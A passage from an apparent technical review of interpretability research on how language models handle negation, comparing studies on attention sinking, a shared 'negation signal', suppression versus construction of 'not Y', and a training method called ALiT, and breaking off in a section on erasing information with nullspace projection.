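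*How Language Models Process Negation* uses this idle state as a form of ablation. "Sinking" a head lets the current token attend only to itself and the first token. Suppose a head at the answer position gives 70% of its attention to the first token, 10% to the current token and 20% to "amphibian". After sinking, the first token gets 87.5%, the current token gets 12.5% and "amphibian" gets none. The researchers chose this method because it should disturb a model less than zeroing its heads would. In the six models they studied, the last token of the prompt already gave these two positions between 63.9% and 79.5% of its attention on average.

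The first token may not be entirely neutral. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text holds global information that shapes the output. But in a text model whose input always starts with the same marker, the first position can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same for every prompt. Sinking a head therefore can't add information about a particular prompt, though an unusually large share of that fixed vector could still disturb later layers.

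### Responding to "not" and still answering wrongly

For *How Language Models Process Negation*, the researchers wrote 81 questions by hand, used GPT-4 to double them to 162, and put each into four templates. This gave 648 pairs of prompts on subjects such as animals, foods, cities and operating systems. Each pair has a negated and an un-negated prompt, each with its own correct answer. In the published example, the un-negated prompt has "indeed" where the negated one has "not", so both are the same length.

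The researchers tested six models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions. Write $y_-$ for the answer that fits the negated prompt ("dog"), $y_+$ for the one that fits the un-negated prompt ("frog"), and $\Delta$ for the logit of $y_-$ minus the logit of $y_+$. A model is *accurate* on a negated prompt if it gives "dog" the higher logit:

$$\Delta(\text{negated}) > 0.$$

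It is *sensitive* to negation if "not" moves the logit difference towards "dog" by any amount:

$$\Delta(\text{negated}) > \Delta(\text{un-negated}).$$

The table shows the percentage of pairs that met each condition.

| Model | Accuracy, un-negated | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 |
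| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 |

Some invented logits show how a model can be sensitive and wrong at the same time:

| Prompt | "frog" | "dog" | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 15 | 9 | −6 |
| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 13 | 12 | −1 |

"Not" reduces the probability of "frog" relative to "dog" from about 400 times in the first prompt to 2.7 times in the second. The pair counts towards sensitivity, but the model still prefers "frog" after "not".

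The low accuracy does not depend much on the particular answer words. When the researchers averaged the logits of several suitable answers, accuracy on negated prompts was 52.8% to 64.2% and sensitivity was 97.1% to 98.9%.

They conclude from the high sensitivity that the models contain a mechanism that processes negation correctly. As a check, they replaced the answers with random tokens 500 times per model and found that the real answers shifted significantly more. This check varies the answers but not the edit to the prompt, so sensitivity remains a lenient measure. Any word that weakens the link between "amphibian" and "frog" could pass the test, and so could "indeed" by strengthening that link in the un-negated prompt. Replacing "indeed" with a word such as "perhaps" would show how much of the shift is specific to "not".

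### The route from "not" to the answer

The researchers then traced how "not" affects the answer, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, with some of the same tests on Mistral 7B. They first took the activations at the last token of the negated phrase, such as "amphibian", reduced them to two dimensions, and trained a linear classifier to tell negated prompts from un-negated ones. By layer 4, the classifier was almost perfect on held-out prompts. Attention must have carried this information there from "not", though at this stage the information might only be that the word "not" appeared.

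Next, to find the attention layers that bring the information to the last token of the prompt, the researchers sank the attention at only that token, in a few neighbouring layers at a time. In Llama, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply when they sank the attention around layer 14. Sinking it around layer 17 improved accuracy, and sinking it in much later layers made little difference.

These experiments used averaged answers instead of single ones, partly because important layers are easier to find when starting accuracy is higher. Llama's starting accuracy was still only 54.6%, so its layer map comes from a model that got nearly half of the prompts wrong.

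A form of path patching also pointed to the middle layers. The researchers replaced the attention output at the chosen layers with the output from the un-negated prompt, then recomputed the later MLPs but kept the attention weights in all other layers fixed. If the answer changes, either the negated information was necessary or the inserted information pushed the model towards "frog". Sinking the same layers inserts nothing from the other prompt, so the agreement between the two tests favours the first explanation.

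Fixing the attention weights excludes one possible route, in which an early layer affects the answer by changing which tokens later heads attend to. That route may matter, because *How Language Models Compute Negation*, a study of factual prompts in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models, found that negation reduces attention to the subject of the sentence in later layers. In its otherwise similar account, negation first combines with the words that express the relation, then reaches the final position in the middle to late layers.

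In the last step, MLPs turn the information into an answer. The researchers measured how much each MLP contributed to the logit difference between "dog" and "frog" on the negated prompt. They compared this with its contribution on the un-negated prompt, and with its contribution on the negated prompt after sinking the important attention layers. The MLPs that scored highest in both comparisons were roughly in layers 17 to 25.

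Sparse autoencoders were used to see what these MLPs add. For a prompt asking for operating systems that are not open source, one feature at layer 21 promoted "Windows" and ".exe". For a prompt about things that are not gases at room temperature, a feature at layer 22 promoted "metal" and "silver".

The final step is the least certain part of the account, partly because such clear cases were rare. The researchers examined about 20 prompts, with about 50 features each, and found 13 interpretable features in 8 of the prompts. In the rest, either the features made no sense to them or the autoencoder failed to reproduce the part of the activation that mattered. They also identified the features by their contribution to the logits and did not report removing them to see whether the answer changed.

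### Construction or suppression?

A model could get from "not an amphibian" to "dog" in at least two ways. It could start with animals in general and then lower the scores of amphibians, which the researchers call *suppression*. Or it could combine "not" and "amphibian" into a new representation that directly favours other animals, which they call *construction*. They conclude that the models do both but that construction contributes more.

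The evidence comes from applying the logit lens to the attention outputs in layers 10 to 18 at the last token. These outputs promoted "solid" when the prompt excluded gases, "America" when it excluded places in Asia, and "inland" when it excluded places near the ocean. When the prompt excluded "Europe", the lowest-scoring tokens included "Europeans" and "european".

To count such cases, the researchers gave the ten most promoted tokens at each layer to another language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and asked which were related to "not Y". It found at least one in over 80% of the examples. It also found at least one suppressed token related to "Y" itself in over 30%. Both counts peaked at layer 14, where sinking attention also did the most damage. This agreement is the best reason to think that the attention outputs there contain more than the word "not".

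The two percentages are poor evidence that construction is stronger than suppression. Far more words fit "not in Asia" than "in Asia", so a match for construction is easier to find. Each prompt also has 90 promoted tokens, and one match is enough. The labelling model was instructed to ignore speculative connections, but the worked example in its instructions counted "commercial" as evidence for "not biodegradable" because commercial things may be unnatural.

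The paper doesn't report how often attention outputs also promote words related to "not Y" on prompts without negation, which would be a useful baseline. If the model promotes "America" when asked for a city that is in Asia, it may just be promoting places. Yoon and colleagues propose instead that the model weakens the original answer and promotes a favoured alternative without computing what "not" excludes.

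### Late attention that favours the un-negated answer

If the models process negation in their middle layers, something later must often override the result. The researchers looked for it by sinking all attention at the last token from a given layer to the end of the model. They tried every starting layer and reported the best one. The table shows percent accuracy on negated prompts, with layers counted from 1.

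| Model | Layers in model | Full model | Late attention sunk | First layer sunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 32 | 50.5 | 67.8 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 | 28 | 57.6 | 65.4 | 23 |
| Qwen3 | 36 | 55.7 | 64.2 | 28 |
| Gemma 2 | 42 | 49.7 | 66.1 | 27 |
| Mistral v0.1 | 32 | 45.2 | 65.9 | 18 |
| OLMo 2 | 32 | 54.0 | 68.7 | 21 |

The paper attributes the models' errors to "shortcut" heads in these later layers. These heads promote words that often occur with "amphibian", even when the prompt negates it.

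They chose the best layer on the same prompts that they used to report the accuracy, which inflates the gains, though probably only modestly for Llama. With 162 separate questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 4 percentage points, even if all four versions of a question succeed or fail together. Llama's gain of 17 points is too large to come mainly from a lucky choice of layer. The gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would have removed this inflation.

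General damage to the models is also an unlikely explanation. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that breaking a model can look like an improvement because it can lower the score of a wrong answer the model had ranked first. But a broken model would choose between the two answers at random and score about 50%, and all six models scored well above that. Accuracy on un-negated prompts also stayed close to its original level, so the models had not simply switched to the other set of answers.

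Reading the answer from an intermediate layer with the logit lens helped less, raising Llama's accuracy only to 53.6%. The logit lens skips the later MLPs as well as the later attention, so the smaller gain fits the finding that MLPs from about layer 17 onwards help produce the right answer. The gain could also be smaller because the logit lens is generally weak at reading intermediate layers.

The paper's explanation, that shortcuts override a working negation mechanism, accounts for only part of the models' errors. Intervening at the most favourable layer reduced Llama's error rate on the negated prompts from 49.5% to 32.2%, so about two-thirds of the errors remained. On those prompts, the mechanism in the middle layers may itself fail, or earlier shortcuts may affect it.

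The researchers also looked for the origin of the shortcut by testing versions of OLMo 2 saved during training. The model was sensitive to negation from an early stage, but its accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply early in training before rising again and levelling off. Guessing would have kept accuracy near 50%, so the fall suggests that the model had learned to prefer the un-negated answer. The researchers suggest that the shortcut heads formed at this point. But the test measured only answers, and any model that learned to associate "amphibian" with "frog" before it learned to use "not" would show a similar fall.

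The whole study covers explicit negation words such as "not", "no" and "cannot". The researchers say they did not test "unhappy", "seldom" or "nobody".

### A negation circuit in GPT-2?

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, report that in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model, a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6 are responsible for how it handles negation. They built 12,000 pairs of affirmative and negated sentences from eight templates, using seven forms of negation and covering subjects such as capitals, abilities, likes and vehicles.

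Their measure, the *Negation Effect Score* (NES), compares the probability of one target word $t$ after the affirmative text $a$ and after the negated text $n$:

$$\text{NES} = \log P(t \mid a) - \log P(t \mid n).$$

Al Mofael and colleagues count a negative score as success and a positive one as failure, so a model succeeds when the target becomes more probable after negation. This seems backwards for many of their sentences. Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.40 after "The capital of France is" and 0.05 after "The capital of France is not". It has correctly lowered the probability of "Paris", but its score is $\log(0.40/0.05) \approx 2.08$, which counts as a failure.

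The study reports an average score of 2.04 and a failure rate of 100% for capitals. By the formula, the target was typically about 7.7 times as probable in the affirmative sentence as in the negated one. If the targets are the true capitals, GPT-2 was right to give them a lower probability in the negated sentence, and it did so every time. For other templates, it is unclear which sentence should make the target more probable. Nothing in "Anna can" or "Anna cannot" determines whether "swim" should follow, so the 60.3% failure rate for abilities is weak evidence of whether GPT-2 understands negation.

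To find the important heads, Al Mofael and colleagues saved each head's output at the end of the affirmative text and inserted it at the end of the negated one. They ranked the heads by how much this changed NES on 938 pairs about abilities, then ran the main tests on 402 other pairs. Inserting the affirmative output of two heads, head 11 in layer 5 and head 4 in layer 4, raised NES. Setting the top-ranked heads to zero also raised it for all five forms of negation tested. Ablating random heads had almost no effect, so the chosen heads influence the target word.

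The formula implies that higher scores reflect a drift away from the affirmative sentence, although Al Mofael and colleagues interpret them as a drift towards it. They intervened only in the negated run, so $P(t \mid a)$ stayed fixed and a higher score can only mean that the target became less probable in the negated run. For abilities, the target was on average more probable in the affirmative run before the intervention, so the score should have moved towards zero if the inserted outputs had made the negated run more like the affirmative one.

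The final test has a separate problem. After ablating the heads, Al Mofael and colleagues "rescued" them by inserting their outputs from the affirmative run, and the score rose further. A rescue normally restores what the ablation removed, which here would be the outputs from the negated run. The researchers acknowledge that their version tests whether the heads can reintroduce an affirmative bias, not whether they can restore the original behaviour.

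The inserted outputs completely overwrite the zeros, so the earlier ablation also doesn't affect the result. The rescue repeats the intervention used to select the heads, but with several heads at once and on new sentences. The experiment could have tested whether the heads are sufficient for negation by inserting negated outputs into the affirmative run and checking whether GPT-2 then behaved as if the sentence contained "not".

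The effects reversed on an outside benchmark, xNot360. Ablating eight heads lowered the average score from 0.762 to 0.755, and inserting the affirmative outputs raised it to 0.764. Al Mofael and colleagues take this as evidence that the same heads matter in natural text but act in a different direction. The 0.007 drop corresponds to a change of only about 0.7% in the target's probability, which is too small to support either conclusion.

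The benchmark also doesn't match their description of it as naturally occurring pairs of affirmative and negated sentences. *A negation detection assessment of GPTs* (Nguyen, Goebel and colleagues, 2023) generated the benchmark's 360 pairs from templates, and in half of them the second sentence deliberately does not negate the first. For example, "If I do not study hard, I will not pass the bar exam" is not the negation of "If I study hard, I will pass the bar exam".

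Al Mofael and colleagues suggest that in their own sentences the heads favour affirmative facts, so ablating them could help GPT-2 handle "not" correctly. On xNot360, they suggest, the heads respond to negation words and ablating them does slight harm. This explanation contradicts their interpretation of the score, under which ablation did harm on their own sentences and helped on xNot360. The explanation fits the results only if a higher score means better handling of negation.

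GPT-2 Small may not be a good place to look for a general negation mechanism. Tariq, Cong and colleagues found in *Decoding Logical Negation in Large Language Models* that its accuracy on artificial logic tasks was close to random and that it relied on which words were present. They then tested Gemma 2 27B, using invented words so that the model could not rely on memorized facts, and found a small set of features at layer 10 that were active for "no", "never", "fail" and the prefix "un-". They could reverse the model's logical state by intervening on these features, which is better evidence for an operation than a response to "not" alone.

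## Evidence from negated questions: what replaces the original answer?

In the study of "not an amphibian" prompts, the researchers scored answers they had chosen in advance, so they could not see what a model would answer by itself. Yoon and colleagues instead asked open questions in pairs, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?". Almost any other city is a correct answer to the second question. They traced how the activation difference between the two prompts changes a model's answer from "Madrid" to a replacement such as "Paris".

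### Repeating the original answer

The researchers took questions from six existing benchmarks, two each on facts, logical reasoning and images, and used fixed rules to write up to four negated versions of each question. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, checked whether each negated question was grammatical and clear, and whether the negation applied to the whole question. It rejected 17% of them, mostly questions with "never", which adds a meaning about time. That left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

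The table shows results for eight models. The second column is each model's accuracy on the original questions. The third is how often its answer changed when the question was negated, counting only questions it had first answered correctly. The last is how often the new answer was of the right kind, such as a city.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Answer changed (%) | Right kind of answer (%) |
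|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

The models therefore repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases. Llama and OLMo were tested on only the four text benchmarks, so their averages are not fully comparable with the others. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies* (Kim, Koo and Lim, 2025) had already reported that models often miss how negation changes a query's meaning.

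Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident in it. They also tended to have a favourite answer for each type of negated question. For example, a model whose favourite for capitals is "Paris" will do well when asked for a city that is not the capital of Spain, but badly when asked the same about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, the answer changed less often when the original answer was also the favourite. Part of this gap may be circular, because repeated answers count towards determining the favourite.

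A changed answer can still be wrong, because a person can have two occupations and the scoring did not check whether the new answer was true. A model that can process "not" might also repeat the original answer because it treats an odd question like "What is not the capital of Spain?" as a typing error.

Yoon and colleagues did not test the strongest models. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between computer-using agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored higher than GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. By November 2026, *EarthRecord* (2026) had tested still newer models on satellite images, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. There appear to be no published results on the paired questions for these stronger models, so the repetition rates may not apply to them.

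*Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence, though from a different task. It tested models on sets of rules such as "proposition x is true if proposition y is not true" and specified how to interpret "not". Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved every problem in the main test, so a general inability to reason with negation does not explain why Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its original answer on about 40% of the negated questions.

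### From "not" to the last token

Yoon and colleagues examined the activations of four open models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers (numbered here from 0). This part of the analysis covers only successful negation.

Write $g(x)$ for the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the original answer on prompt $x$. If an intervention on the negated prompt changes this gap to $g_{\text{int}}$, the *gap shift* is

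$$\frac{g(x_{\text{neg}}) - g_{\text{int}}}{g(x_{\text{neg}}) - g(x)}.$$

A gap shift of 0% means no change, and 100% means the gap returns to its value on the original question. Suppose the gap is 2 on the negated question and −8 on the original one. An intervention that lowers the first gap to −0.5 has a gap shift of only 25%, but the model now prefers "Madrid". Modest gap shifts can therefore change many answers.

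To trace the negation's route, the researchers replaced the information that attention carries from one group of words to another with the corresponding information from the paired prompt. They did this four neighbouring layers at a time.

| Route in Gemma 3 12B | Layers with the largest effect | Gap shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "not" to the category words ("the capital of") | 8–11 | 15.1 |
| Category words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
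| Other words to the last token | 22–25 | 21.9 |
| "Spain" to the last token | 28–31 | 15.6 |
| "not" directly to the last token | not given | 1.3 |

Negation apparently combines with the words that specify the kind of answer before it reaches the position where the model answers. *How Language Models Compute Negation* describes the same order. By contrast, most of the effect of the route from "Spain" comes from a change in how much the last token attends to "Spain", and little comes from a change in the information stored there. Each row is a separate intervention and the routes can overlap, so the percentages can't be added together and don't prove a single fixed sequence.

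### The negation signal

In the middle layers of Gemma 3 12B, the activation differences at the last token are closely aligned with their mean (average cosine 0.853). Yoon and colleagues call this mean the *negation signal*. It is an average over questions about cities, people, colours and other topics, so it cannot encode that Madrid is the answer to exclude.

The researchers subtracted the signal from the last token of the negated prompt at one layer and let the model continue. In Gemma 3 12B, this restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The next table gives results for all four models at a fixed layer, where they subtracted exactly one mean difference.

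| Model | Layer | Original answer before (%) | Original answer after (%) | Gap shift (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 13.8 | 40.1 | 22.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24 | 4.6 | 41.8 | 24.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 19.6 | 19.7 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 24 | 1.1 | 11.6 | 0.5 |

The two Gemma results are good evidence that the model uses the activation difference. Unlike in the translation study, subtracting the mean difference once was enough, so the intervention stays much closer to the effect of a real "not". The main weakness is that the study describes no test with random directions of the same length. Any disturbance that weakened the processing of "not" might bring back "Madrid", the model's default answer.

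Layer 24 was a poor choice for Llama and Qwen, whose largest gap shifts came at layers 13 and 18. A later experiment on factual questions repeated the subtraction while the model wrote its answer. The gap shift was 21.0% at layer 14 of Llama but only 5.0% at layer 16 of Qwen. The evidence for a single shared signal is therefore weakest in Qwen.

### What the signal changes

Next, the researchers looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons that respond to the signal in later layers. (A neuron is one of the values that an MLP computes internally before producing its output.) They ranked heads by how much their attention changed under negation. For neurons they used *attribution patching*, which estimates the effect of each neuron from a gradient instead of running a separate intervention:

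$$S_j = \Delta m_j\,\frac{\partial g}{\partial m_j}.$$

Here $\Delta m_j$ is the change in neuron $j$ under negation, and the derivative estimates how much the answer gap moves per unit of that change. The top 1% of neurons accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score.

To check the estimates, the researchers reset the top five heads and top 256 neurons to their values from the original question while the model read the negated one. They compared the resulting shift in the gap with the shift from resetting randomly chosen components in the same layers.

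| Components reset | Gemma 3 4B (%) | Random, 4B (%) | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Random, 12B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five heads | 29.5 | 12.0 | 21.4 | 2.1 |
| 256 neurons | 22.0 | −0.3 | 24.7 | 0.1 |
| Both | 36.5 | 12.0 | 35.2 | 2.2 |

These components clearly matter, and the researchers sort their effects into three mechanisms.

The first mechanism is weaker retrieval of the original answer. Under negation, some heads attend less to "Spain", so they add less support for "Madrid". The clearest example is head 13 in layer 31. Resetting only what it reads from the answer-related words raised the log-probability of the original answer by 0.129, which makes the answer about 14% more probable, but the gap shift was only 0.8%. The five-head result is much larger, but it doesn't test retrieval cleanly because the set includes heads that the researchers assign to the second mechanism. The 15.6% shift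 for the whole route from "Spain" to the last token is better evidence of weaker retrieval.

The second mechanism is a stronger signal about the kind of answer required. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and, according to the logit lens, promote many answers of the right kind. The evidence for this mechanism is mixed. Head 8 in layer 25 supported such answers slightly less with negation than without it (0.069 against 0.081 on the study's scale). Removing its output raised the log-probability of the original answer by 1.468 and lowered that of the replacement by 0.489. If the head only promoted capitals in general, removing its output should have made both answers less likely, so it also seems to help reject the original answer.

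In the third mechanism, neurons promote particular replacements. Resetting the 256 neurons lowered the log-probability of the model's replacement by 2.47, so they support it. But it also raised the log-probability of the original answer by 4.05, making that answer about 57 times as probable. Doubling the neurons' response to negation lowered the log-probability of the original answer by 8.26 and that of the replacement by 1.06. These neurons therefore suppress the original answer at least as much as they promote a new one. They also tend to promote similar candidates within a category, even when the original answers differ.

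A final experiment linked the signal to these components. On 612 factual pairs, subtracting the signal from Gemma 3 12B restored the original answer in 56.6% of cases. When the researchers subtracted the signal but held the selected heads and neurons at their normal negated values, the rate fell to 17.4%, which was 39.3 percentage points lower than when they held random components instead. Much of the signal's effect on the answer must therefore pass through these components. The rate fell less in the other three models, from 50.4% to 34.3% in Gemma 3 4B, from 21.3% to 13.6% in Llama and from 11.1% to 2.6% in Qwen.

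### The kind of answer and the choice of answer

If negation changes which answer the model prefers but not the kind of answer, different parts of the activation might encode the preferred answer and its kind. Yoon and colleagues used distributed alignment search to learn two kinds of four-dimensional subspace from questions without negation. Swapping the *category space* between a question about a city and one about a sport should make the model favour answers of the other kind. Swapping the *candidate space* between the questions about Spain and France should move the model from "Madrid" towards "Paris".

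On new factual questions from PopQA, swaps in the candidate space of Gemma 3 12B produced gap shifts of 32% to 38%, compared with at most 0.2% for random subspaces. Swaps in the category space strongly changed the preferred kind of answer but moved the preference between two answers of the same kind by only 4.6%. In Llama, swaps in the candidate space produced smaller shifts of 9% to 14%.

The researchers then held both subspaces fixed and compared original with negated questions. Negation left the activations largely unchanged in the category space but moved them in the candidate space. Within a category, it tended to move them in the same direction whatever the original answer was, towards the model's most common replacement answer.

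This result matters most for interpreting the activation difference. If the difference encoded the instruction to exclude the original answer, the movement should depend on that answer, pointing away from Madrid for Spain and away from Paris for France. A shared movement towards Paris gives a correct answer for Spain only by coincidence. Exclusion could still be encoded elsewhere in the activation, since the two subspaces cover only a few dimensions. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that a small movement in the category space does not prove that the model still uses that space under negation.

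### Why some answers survive negation

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred but were weaker. The attention of head 13 in layer 31 to the answer-related words fell from 36.3% to 8.6% in successful cases and from 38.1% to 17.2% in failures. The questions in the two groups might differ in difficulty, but the gap remained across 150 questions where the model succeeded with some wordings of the negation and failed with others. For these questions, attention was 8.5% in the successes and 16.2% in the failures.

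They then strengthened the changes in 606 cases where the model had repeated the original answer. Removing what five retrieval heads read from "Spain" and similar words still left repetition at 94.9%. Doubling the response of the 256 neurons reduced it to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. Weak suppression is therefore a plausible cause of many failures, but intervening on the retrieval heads does little to fix them. The measure counts any new answer as a success, even one of the wrong kind.

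Yoon and colleagues argue that failures occur when suppression is too weak for a strongly supported answer, which would explain why confident answers survive more often. One of their own tests doesn't support the most direct version of this explanation, that failures come from unusually strong retrieval, because the retrieval heads didn't give the original answer more support in those cases. On questions without negation, the average support was 0.047 in failures and 0.084 in successes, with no clear difference. In Gemma 3 4B, the support was significantly lower in failures. The confidence must come at least partly from elsewhere in the model.

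### Training a larger response to "not"

The researchers used this diagnosis to design a training method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training* (ALiT). It takes the change that "not" already makes to the model's logits and enlarges it until a different answer wins. For a question $x$ and its negated version $x_{\text{neg}}$, the target logits are

$$\widetilde{\text{logit}}(\beta) = \text{logit}(x) + \beta\left[\text{logit}(x_{\text{neg}}) - \text{logit}(x)\right], \qquad \beta \ge 1.$$

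With $\beta = 1$, the target is just the model's existing response to the negated question. ALiT chooses the smallest $\beta$, up to a limit of 20, for which some other token beats the original answer by as much as the original answer beat its closest rival on the original question. Here is an invented example with only two candidates:

| Answer | Original question | Negated question | Target with $\beta = 8/3$ |
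|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | 12 | 10 | 6.7 |
| Paris | 8 | 9 | 10.7 |

"Madrid" led by 4 on the original question, so "Paris" must lead by 4 in the target. If the logits for "Madrid" had been 16 and 14, the required lead would be 8 and $\beta$ would rise to 5.3. The correction therefore grows with the original answer's lead.

Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{KL}}\left(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{neg}})\,\|\,\tilde{p}\right)\right] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}.$$

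The first term measures how far the trained model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the target probabilities $\tilde{p}$ at the first token of the answer. The second penalises changes to the model's answers on questions without negation, with $\lambda$ set to 4.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three standard methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to give a specific alternative answer taken from another question of the same type. *Unlikelihood training* lowers the probability of the original answer. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains the model to prefer the alternative to the original answer. In the table, the first number in each cell is for new PopQA questions and the second is for the other five benchmarks. Diversity is the share of answers that differ from the most common one.

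| Method | Answer changed (%) | Right kind of answer (%) | Diversity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |

ALiT was the only method that did well on all three measures. Supervised fine-tuning changed the answer slightly more often than ALiT, but mostly by teaching the model a stock reply for each type of question. Unlikelihood training and DPO often produced the wrong kind of answer. ALiT barely affected general ability, and the average score on four unrelated benchmarks fell from 78.0% to 77.7%.

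When the original answer was also the model's favourite under negation, ALiT changed the answer in 40.2% of cases, up from 34.2%, while supervised fine-tuning lowered the rate to 18.8%. For all other questions, the ALiT rate was 67.1%. Both ALiT figures are below its overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0%. This would be impossible if all these figures averaged the same cases in the same way. The paper does not explain the discrepancy, which may come from weighting the benchmarks differently.

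ALiT's training targets contain no outside information about which answers are suitable, only an enlarged version of the model's own response to "not". Training on them still produced the right kind of answer almost every time. This suggests that the untrained model's response to "not" usually points in a useful direction even when it is too small to change the answer, which is consistent with the failure analysis.

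ALiT's improvement is much weaker evidence for the three mechanisms. ALiT acts on the output probabilities and can change any part of the model that its adapters reach. The paper reports no measurements of the heads or neurons after training, so the improvement could have come from a different mechanism. It also doesn't compare ALiT with a version that uses the same $\beta$ for every question, so we can't tell whether adapting $\beta$ to confidence matters.

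### Constructing "not Y" or falling back on a favourite

*How Language Models Process Negation* concludes that models construct a representation of "not Y" more than they suppress "Y". Yoon and colleagues present their work as a more detailed account of both construction and suppression, but the two studies disagree about how much the replacement depends on the excluded answer. If the model constructs "not Y", the replacement should change with Y, whereas a model that falls back on a favourite answer gives the same replacement each time and is wrong whenever that favourite is the answer to exclude.

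| | *How Language Models Process Negation* | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | An animal that is not an amphibian is a | What is not the capital of Spain? |
| What "not" excludes | a named class, with many members | an answer the model must recall |
| Main models | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, before instruction training | Gemma 3 12B, after instruction training |
| Cases used for the mechanism | all prompts, about half answered wrongly | only successful changes of answer |
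| Components | whole attention and MLP layers | single heads and neurons |
| Main readout | words promoted by attention outputs | change in answer probabilities after resetting components |
| Cause of errors | late attention promotes the un-negated answer | suppression is too weak, or the favourite is the original answer |

Differences between the prompts may explain some of the disagreement. "Not an amphibian" names the class to exclude, so a model can combine "not" and "amphibian" before it has retrieved any particular animal. "Not the capital of Spain" doesn't name Madrid, so a model would have to retrieve Madrid before it could specifically exclude it, and the weaker attention to "Spain" makes that less likely.

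The readouts also differ in what they can show. Without a baseline from un-negated prompts, the logit-lens finding of "America" after "not in Asia" could mean either that the model constructs an answer from the negation or that "America" is its default answer for places. Resetting components gives stronger causal evidence, but it measures the gap between two chosen answers, which can't show whether the model represents everything outside Y.

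Both studies find that information follows broadly the same route, from nearby words to the last token and then through later MLPs, and both find suppression and promotion together. Suppression also occurs without negation. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025), which studied questions with several correct answers, found that attention promotes information about the subject in the middle layers and suppresses it in later ones.

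The two explanations of errors may partly describe the same event. A late head that still attends to "Spain" after "not" promotes the original answer, much like the "shortcut" heads that promote "frog". Disabling all late attention removed about a third of Llama's errors on the amphibian-style prompts, while removing the contribution of five retrieval heads fixed only about 5% of Gemma's repetitions. The first intervention covered far more heads and the tasks differ, so the numbers don't show which explanation accounts for more errors.

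An experiment with activation differences could distinguish between the two accounts. Researchers would choose a model that most often answers negated questions about capitals with "Paris" but still answers "What is not the capital of France?" correctly, perhaps with "London". They would subtract the model's last-token activation on the original question about France from its last-token activation on the negated one, then add the difference while the model reads "What is the capital of Spain?".

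| Source of the added difference | If the model constructs "not Y" | If the model suppresses and uses a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Spain | "Madrid" falls | "Madrid" falls, "Paris" rises |
| Question about France | "Paris" falls, "Madrid" changes little | "Madrid" falls, "Paris" rises |

In Gemma 3 12B, the difference should be taken from around layer 24, where the signal has arrived but attention to the country has not yet had its main effect. In later layers, the difference for France would include the lost support for "Paris" under either account. Running the same test in the same model on "A city that is not in Asia is" and "A city that is not in Europe is" would show whether naming the excluded class leads a model to construct "not Y".

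## Evidence from removing information, and how far interventions can be trusted

If a model relies on a record of "not" in its activations, erasing that record should change its answers. Removal experiments test this prediction. Unlike steering and interchange, they don't replace the information they remove.

### Erasing a property step by step

The best-known method is *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP), which alternates between training a probe and deleting the direction that the probe uses:

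1. Train a linear classifier to read the property from the activations. Its weights give a direction $w$, scaled here to length one.
2. Remove each activation's component along that direction: $h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until no classifier beats guessing the most common value.

A researcher can also do the opposite and keep only the directions that the classifiers used. The table shows both operations on invented activations with two coordinates, where the classifier's direction is $(1, 0)$.

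| Sentence | Original | Direction removed | Only that direction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negated, about trains | (2, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
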